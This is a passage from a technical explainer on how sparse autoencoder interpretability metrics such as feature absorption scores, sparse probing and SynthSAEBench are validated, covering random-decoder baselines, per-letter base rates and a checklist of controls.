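Chanin and colleagues found that F1 peaked at a moderate L0 on average, but the peak varied by letter. For rare letters such as Z, F1 was highest at the lowest L0, while for others it peaked at an L0 of about 30 to 50.

Base rates probably explain much of this. The same false positive rate lowers precision more when true cases are rare, so rare letters benefit most from the higher precision of sparser SAEs. The example below uses a list of 30,000 words, of which 2,860 start with S and 103 start with X. Those two counts are the numbers of words that the probe classified correctly in the *SAEBench* results file. The list size and the latents' error rates are invented.

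| SAE | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 for S | F1 for X | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low L0 | 0.60 | 0.05% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Higher L0 | 0.90 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The higher L0 is better for S but much worse for X. A researcher who looked only at the average would choose the lower L0, even though S has almost 28 times as many words as X. Adding a few common letters to the average would reverse that choice. In both cases, the researcher would miss that the best L0 depends on the letter.

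Averages can also hide differences in absorption. Chanin and colleagues' results for each letter show wide variation in which letters a given SAE absorbs. Suppose one SAE absorbs 10% of S words and no X words, and another absorbs 10% of X words and no S words. Both average 5% over the two letters, but the first absorbs 286 words and the second absorbs 10.

The rare letters also add noise. If an SAE absorbs five of the 103 X words, the rate is 5%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 11%. For S, the same rate would be accurate to within a percentage point. A table of each letter's word count, precision, recall and absorption rate would show these problems, and an average weighted by word count could accompany the simple average.

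### Latents that fire very often

How often a latent fires limits how well it can match a concept. Suppose the concept holds for a share $\pi$ of tokens and the latent fires on a share $q$. If $q$ is larger than $\pi$, the latent's precision can't exceed $\pi/q$. If $q$ is smaller, its recall can't exceed $q/\pi$. Researchers who know roughly how common the concept is can therefore reject some candidates for the main latent without labels for individual tokens.

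Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens are called dense. They seem to reflect something in the model's own activations, though many researchers have suspected that they are by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer. When they removed all the directions that dense latents covered and trained a new SAE on the remaining activations, it learned very few dense latents. Dense latents still appeared when they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents.

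Some dense latents carry information about letters. For each latent in one layer, Sun and colleagues listed the 100 output tokens that its decoder direction promotes most and the 100 that it suppresses most. For 114 latents, at least 90% of the tokens in one of the lists started with the same character. Of these, 21 were dense, or 20% of all dense latents in the layer. One dense latent, which fires on 16% of tokens, mostly affects tokens that start with R. Other latents are narrower, such as one for words that start with "br", which fires on 0.6% of tokens.

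These latents relate to the first letter of the next token, whereas the first-letter tests ask about the current one. In the prompt `dog has the first letter:`, the token after `_dog` is `_has`, so one of these latents at `_dog` would relate to H, not D. Someone who chose a "starts with D" latent by looking at the tokens it promotes could easily pick the wrong one. The R latent would also look like a poor detector. If 4% of next tokens start with R, its precision is at most 25%, but it may still be useful by making R words slightly more likely in many contexts.

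Dense latents can also inflate the projection absorption score. They often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so unless the pair is at right angles to the probe direction, one member will have a positive cosine with the probe. Suppose this cosine is 0.05 and the latent fires at 60 on most words, whatever their first letter. It then adds 3 units to each of those words' projections. If an S word has a total projection of 10, with 7 from the main latent and 3 from this one, the score under the settings in the *SAEBench* paper would be 0.30 without any absorption. Subtracting each latent's average contribution on words that don't start with S would remove most of this effect.

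Deleting dense latents before the test would be risky because some represent real signals. But a high firing rate isn't evidence of a real signal. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they studied, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of several sparse concepts.

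## Checking the metrics against known features, random baselines and other concepts

A metric can fail, so researchers test it on cases where they already know what the score should be. They generate activations from known concepts, or build SAEs with random parts and check that they score badly. They also try the metrics on concepts other than first letters, because a metric that works for spelling may not work for others.

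### Artificial activations with known concepts

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a language model, so nobody can check directly how many of them an SAE has found. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid this problem in *SynthSAEBench* by generating 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 concept directions that they chose.

The data is meant to include everything that makes real activations difficult. Of the concepts, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below the root, and each parent has four children. A child can be present only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together. Other correlations link concepts across the trees. The most common concept can be present on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%, and inputs contain 34 concepts on average. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably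 have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

Two scores compare the SAE's latents with the true concepts. The first compares their directions by pairing each latent with a different concept, so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and averaging the pairs' cosine similarities. A random dictionary would score roughly 0.15 instead of zero, because almost any direction has a neighbour that close among 16,384 directions. The second compares when they fire by treating each latent as a detector of the concept with the closest direction and averaging the F1 scores.

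Absorption lowers both scores, but feature hedging would too, so neither score isolates absorption. In the earlier example, a parent concept appears alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%. Under full absorption, the parent's latent has a cosine of 1 with its concept and the child's latent has a cosine of 0.71 with its own, so the direction score is 0.85. The parent's latent has an F1 of 0.89 because it misses a fifth of its cases. The child's latent is equally close to both concepts, so its F1 is 1 if the score matches it to the child and 0.33 if it matches it to the parent. The benchmark's metrics don't count absorption directly, but researchers could, because the benchmark records which concepts are present on every input. They would list the inputs on which a parent's latent doesn't fire and a child's latent supplies the parent's direction.

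Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, with an F1 of about 0.88, although their reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but did badly on both scores. Logistic regression probes for the 4,096 most common concepts reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the gap between SAEs and probes appears even when every concept is a single direction. Part of the gap may come from the thresholds, because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise F1 but counted a latent as firing whenever it was above zero.

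The ranking of designs seems to depend on how people train them. When Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark with the settings from their own synthetic experiment, TopK came first and Matryoshka last, with average similarities of 0.64 and 0.31 at an L0 of 20. They used a different similarity score, so these numbers aren't comparable with the ones above. Dead latents may partly explain why a design can be best in one study and worst in another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs improved when they changed the part of the loss that revives dead latents.

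The benchmark can't establish how SAEs behave on a language model, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess the number of concepts, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy, and real models may have structure that nobody thought to include. They describe it as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails on data this favourable is unlikely to work on a real model, but success is much weaker evidence that it will work on one.

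### Testing the tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits six of the tests in *SAEBench* and uses these activations for three of them. David Chanin also led the original absorption study. For the synthetic part, he trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0 values, and checked whether SAEs that recovered the true directions better also scored better.

Sparse probing did fairly well. The table gives rank correlations between sparse probing accuracy and the direction score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the SAEs rank in the same order on both measures.

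| Concept that the probe looks for | $k = 1$ | $k = 4$ | $k = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 4,096 most common | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of two or three of these | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| One of the rarer concepts | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The second row is more like a first letter than the first row is. Chanin suggests that a model may represent "starts with L" as "starts with capital L or with small l". If the SAE has split such a concept, no single latent will capture it. This would explain why the correlation is weakest at $k = 1$.

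The last row is a negative control. An SAE with 4,096 latents should use them for common concepts, so its score on concepts that it has no latent for shouldn't reflect its quality. On the standard data, the correlations are low, as expected. But when Chanin made all concepts 1.5 times as common, the correlation at $k = 16$ rose to 0.73, and when he made their strengths more variable, it rose to 0.67. Each figure comes from only nine SAEs. His explanation is that a probe can detect a missing concept through latents for correlated concepts, at least when the missing one occurs often enough. One real example is the latent for punctuation that seemed to detect AI-written text.

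Sparse probing also fails to distinguish between SAEs that are still far from perfect. At $k = 16$, accuracy on single common concepts was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An accuracy of 0.99 is less impressive given that half of the test examples contained the concept, since precision would be much lower if the concept were rare.

The scores are also noisy. Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. With five runs, this threshold is 3.93 standard deviations, which is 0.035 for standard sparse probing at $k = 1$ and 0.004 for sae-probes, a version based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. The standard version uses five datasets, so the larger number of tasks probably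 explains much of the reduction in noise, and sae-probes also tunes its probes more carefully.

These thresholds account for randomness in the test but not in training. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On standard sparse probing at $k = 1$, a different variant scored best for each seed, so a comparison based on one training run per variant would have picked the best design mostly by luck.

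Chanin also included a perfect SAE, whose latents have exactly the right directions and fire exactly when they should. One of the six tests measures how well removing a few latents erases an unwanted concept. The perfect SAE scored worse on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and he recommends that researchers stop using that test.

### What the audit left out

Chanin left the absorption metric out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't a general measure of quality. This is a fair reason not to rank SAEs by absorption alone, but a diagnostic metric can also be noisy or biased, and the audit's checks would apply to it with small changes. Without those checks, we don't know how closely an absorption score follows the true amount of absorption, or how much it varies when researchers repeat the test on the same SAE.

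Dalili and Mahdavi trained each of their SAEs for GPT-2 small three times, which gives a first estimate of the noise. For BatchTopK, the graded absorption score on first letters averaged 25.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. The same formula with three runs instead of five gives a multiplier of about 6.1, so two single runs would have to differ by about 14 points to be distinguishable from noise. Much of that threshold comes from having only three runs, which leaves the standard deviation uncertain. The gap between BatchTopK (0.49) and Matryoshka (0.05) on Gemma 2 2B would easily exceed such a threshold, but most of the smaller differences between designs would not.

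A perfect SAE would be the most useful addition. It has no absorption, so it should score zero. Under the settings in the *SAEBench* paper, however, unrelated latents would raise its projection score. By the earlier estimate for a space of 768 dimensions, 30 other latents that fire about as strongly as the main one would contribute around 0.43 units for each unit from the main latent. That gives a score of 0.30 on the half or so of inputs that meet the score's second condition, and an average of roughly 0.15 overall.

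### SAEs with random parts

The opposite check is to run a metric on an SAE that can't have learned much. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such baselines on Gemma 2 2B:

- The frozen decoder keeps random decoder directions throughout training. Only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
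- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder directions, so what each latent responds to is fixed in advance apart from its threshold. The decoder learns as usual.

Every SAE had 73,728 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The probing tasks included professions, product reviews, languages and news topics. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

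| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Probing accuracy, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the frozen decoder's score of 0.69 and the trained SAE's 0.72. The gap is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin requires between two single runs of this kind of test, and the frozen decoder's improvement over guessing is about 87% of the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that probing scores can be high just because the dictionary is large. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept, and the probe uses the best one.

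But the frozen decoder is a weak test of that explanation, because a sparse probe uses only the latents' activations, and these come from an encoder that is fully trained in this baseline. The latents may have learned to detect concepts even though their decoder directions are random. The frozen encoder is a better comparison for chance matches. It scored 0.64, which is 62% of the way from guessing to the trained score, and the difference from the trained SAE was statistically significant. Across BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs at two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs significantly outperformed the frozen versions in 21 of 30 single-latent comparisons. Training does help, but much less than the gap between the trained score of 0.72 and the guessing score of 0.50 would suggest.

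The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because its directions can move during training. The researchers calculate that the chance of any latent having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given concept direction is below $10^{-315}$. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a concept at right angles to that starting point. Latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent in Gemma Scope, has a cosine of about 0.6 with the probe, so a soft-frozen SAE could have a first-letter latent that is equally well aligned. Tighter limits of 0.9 and 0.95 would allow cosines of only 0.44 and 0.31. At those limits, single-latent accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, so this movement can't explain much of the probing score.

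Scoring above 0.50 is not enough to show that a concept has its own latent. The concept's best latent should also beat the best latent, chosen the same way, in a frozen-encoder SAE of the same width. First letters may well pass this test, since their main latents can have F1 scores above 0.8 and a random direction is unlikely to pick out words starting with S that well. But Korznikov and colleagues didn't test first letters, so the margin is unknown.

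Chanin ran two related controls on a trained Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. In the first, he shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. In the second, he replaced the weights with random ones and kept the same L0. RAVEL, shown in the third column, tests whether editing latents can change one fact about a place or person without changing others.

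| SAE | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Decoder directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the reconstruction but leaves sparse probing scores unchanged. A good probing score therefore shows that a latent detects the concept, but not what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

Neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Chanin measured absorption on these baselines. The ablation test could make a useless SAE look free of absorption. In an SAE with shuffled or random decoder directions, few latents would contribute much of the S direction, so there would rarely be a single dominant substitute on the words that the main latent misses. The S direction would mostly sit in the error term, which the ablation test adds back, so the measured rate would probably be close to zero. Under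 the *SAEBench* paper's settings, the projection score could instead overstate absorption. The main latents would contribute almost nothing, so the small positive contributions of unrelated latents could push the score towards 1. Both problems are easy to catch by first checking that the reference probe still detects the concept in the reconstruction.

### Months, colours and animals

Most published absorption scores are for first letters. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. The parent is the family, such as "month", and the children are its members. They used occurrences of these words in ordinary text instead of a fixed prompt. This is closer to how people would use a latent, but the labels are less certain because "may" isn't always a month and "orange" isn't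 always a colour.

They wanted to test the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), a new design they introduced in June 2026. It replaces single latents with groups of six that switch on and off together, so that one group can represent a concept with several dimensions. In Mistral 7B, for example, the activations for months form a ring in calendar order, and no single direction can describe a position on a ring. A standard SAE spreads the months over many latents.

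All the SAEs in the table were trained on the same data from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, and each has 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active latents per token.

| Design | First letters, graded score | Concept families, graded score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 55.2% |
| SASA, groups of six | 11.3% | 23.9% |
| SASA, groups of two | 13.9% | 43.4% |

Both designs have about twice as much measured absorption on families as on first letters. If this holds for other models, first-letter tests understate absorption. But the two tests use different prompts, labels and numbers of children, so comparing the two columns can't show that families are harder to represent.

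The comparison between designs is cleaner for first letters, where Dalili and Mahdavi scored each latent separately in every SAE. For families, they scored a whole SASA group as one unit but still counted each BatchTopK latent separately. If six latents share the concept "month", this can count as absorption in a BatchTopK SAE but as success in SASA, where the six belong to one group. With groups of two, family absorption rises to 43.4%, close to the 46.4% of a Matryoshka SAE, while first-letter absorption hardly changes, which suggests that the difference in scoring matters. Larger groups may represent families better, or they may score better just because they are larger units, and we can't tell which from these scores. Allowing standard SAEs up to six main latents per family would help distinguish these explanations. Dalili and Mahdavi did allow this in another test, which measured how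 often the selected latents identify the member of the family that is present. Accuracy was 86.2% for SASA and 68.9% for BatchTopK, so grouping seems to have some real benefit.

The family scores also vary a lot between training runs. TopK averaged 52.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 18 points, which is too much noise for comparisons of single runs to be useful.

Both standard metrics assume that one probe direction captures the concept, which is a problem for concepts with several dimensions. A probe for "is a month" may find a direction that all months share, but the latents that cover parts of the ring of months will each contain some of that direction. A latent for "spring months" has not clearly absorbed anything, and neither has a latent for lowercase l.

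### HiPACE and the reverse kind of absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) also goes beyond letters, but it uses "absorption" in nearly the opposite sense, for the collapse of several child concepts into one parent direction. An SAE with a perfect "fruit" latent and no latents for apples or bananas has strong absorption in this sense and none in the first-letter sense. A low score on one test is therefore not evidence of a low score on the other. The paper separates three questions: whether the dictionary contains a parent direction, whether the children's latents fire, and whether a latent skips part of its concept. The first-letter metrics address only the third.

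The study is still useful for its controls, which caught a mistake. The researchers took families from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning, and studied public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. Their theory predicts that a parent direction takes over when the sparsity penalty exceeds a threshold. Families whose members differ more have a higher threshold, so they should show less collapse.

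Before looking at the results, they registered a measure of collapse. For each family, they found the latent that was most often the strongest and calculated the share of examples on which it was strongest. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between this share and the threshold, but the correlation was +0.41.

The correlations have the wrong sign mostly because of family size. If each child has its own latent, the most common latent accounts for a quarter of the examples in a family of four and a tenth in a family of ten. The measure therefore falls as families get larger, even when nothing has collapsed. The estimated threshold contains the factor $K/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of children, and this also falls, from 1.33 for four children to 1.11 for ten. Because both quantities fall with family size, they will correlate positively whatever the SAE does. Subtracting the $1/K$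 baseline reduced the correlations to nearly zero. An absorption test on concept families could have the same problem, since a parent with more children has more potential absorbers.

They then developed a new measure on 50 families. It compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the family's shared direction with how closely they match the individual children, and corrects for family size. Because they chose the measure after seeing data, they fixed every detail before applying it to new families.

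| Layer | Correlation, 50 original families | Correlation, new families | Number of new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 | −0.61 | 75 |
| 11 | −0.93 | −0.91 | 41 |

As a further check, they replaced each family's children with words from other families, 500 times. None of the shuffles gave a correlation as strong as the real families did. Another version of the measure failed this check at layer 11, so the check can reject some versions of the measure.

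Shuffling the children shows that the results depend on the families, but it doesn't show that they depend on the SAE. The threshold and the new measure both depend on the model's activations for the same words. Families whose members have similar activations might get a low threshold and a large gap with almost any set of decoder directions. Repeating the measurement with a frozen random decoder would test this. The researchers note that they didn't match the shuffled families for word frequency or similar spelling, and the results come from one small model.

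The interventions don't single out a parent latent either. Adding the parent direction to the activation at layer 6 made the model slightly more likely to name the right category, and adding a random direction had almost no effect. But adding a child's direction had the same median effect as adding the parent's.

### Searching without labels

All of these tests require someone to choose a concept first. For a concept like deception, it would be better to find absorption from the SAE alone. The one attempt described so far searched for pairs of latents that have similar effects but never fire together, but many of the pairs it found had nothing to do with absorption.

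Comparing decoder directions wouldn't solve this, as a rough calculation shows. The cosine with the S direction is 0.12 for the "short" latent and about 0.6 for the "starts with S" latent. If the two latents share only the S direction, their cosine with each other is only about 0.07. An SAE with 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, and if their directions were random in 2,304 dimensions, more than 30,000 pairs would be at least that similar. Requiring that the two latents never fire together would remove few of these pairs, because most pairs of sparse latents rarely do.

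Sibling latents also cause false alarms. If the "dog" and "bird" latents have both absorbed "animal", both contain the "animal" direction, and they never fire together when only one animal is present. They therefore look like a parent and a child that has absorbed it, although neither has absorbed the other.

The parent and child features in *SynthSAEBench* are all known, so researchers could use it to count how many real cases of absorption a search finds and how many of its pairs are false. The published search would need changes to run on this benchmark, because it relies on effects in later layers and artificial activations have no later layers to affect. Until a search does well on such data, its results are best treated as suggestions for concepts to label and test.

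### A checklist of controls

Each control rules out a particular mistake, so the ones worth running depend on the claim.

| Control | False conclusion that it prevents |
|---|---|
| Random labels for the reference probe | The model represents the concept, when the probe has memorised words |
| The reference probe on the reconstruction | The SAE has no absorption, when it has lost the concept altogether |
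| A frozen-encoder SAE of the same width | Training gave the concept a latent, when a large random dictionary has one nearly as good |
| A concept that the dictionary lacks | A latent tracks the concept, when it tracks a correlated one |
| Precision of the main latents | The SAE avoids absorption, when its main latent fires on almost everything |
| A random direction, or a perfect SAE on synthetic data | Other latents have absorbed the concept, when the score is background |
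| Equal L0 and width, with several training runs | A new design absorbs less, when it is less sparse or had a lucky seed |
| Shuffled families and a correction for family size | The SAE has learned a hierarchy, when the score reflects the number of children |
| New concepts, with every setting fixed in advance | The result is general, when the researchers fitted the measure to their examples |
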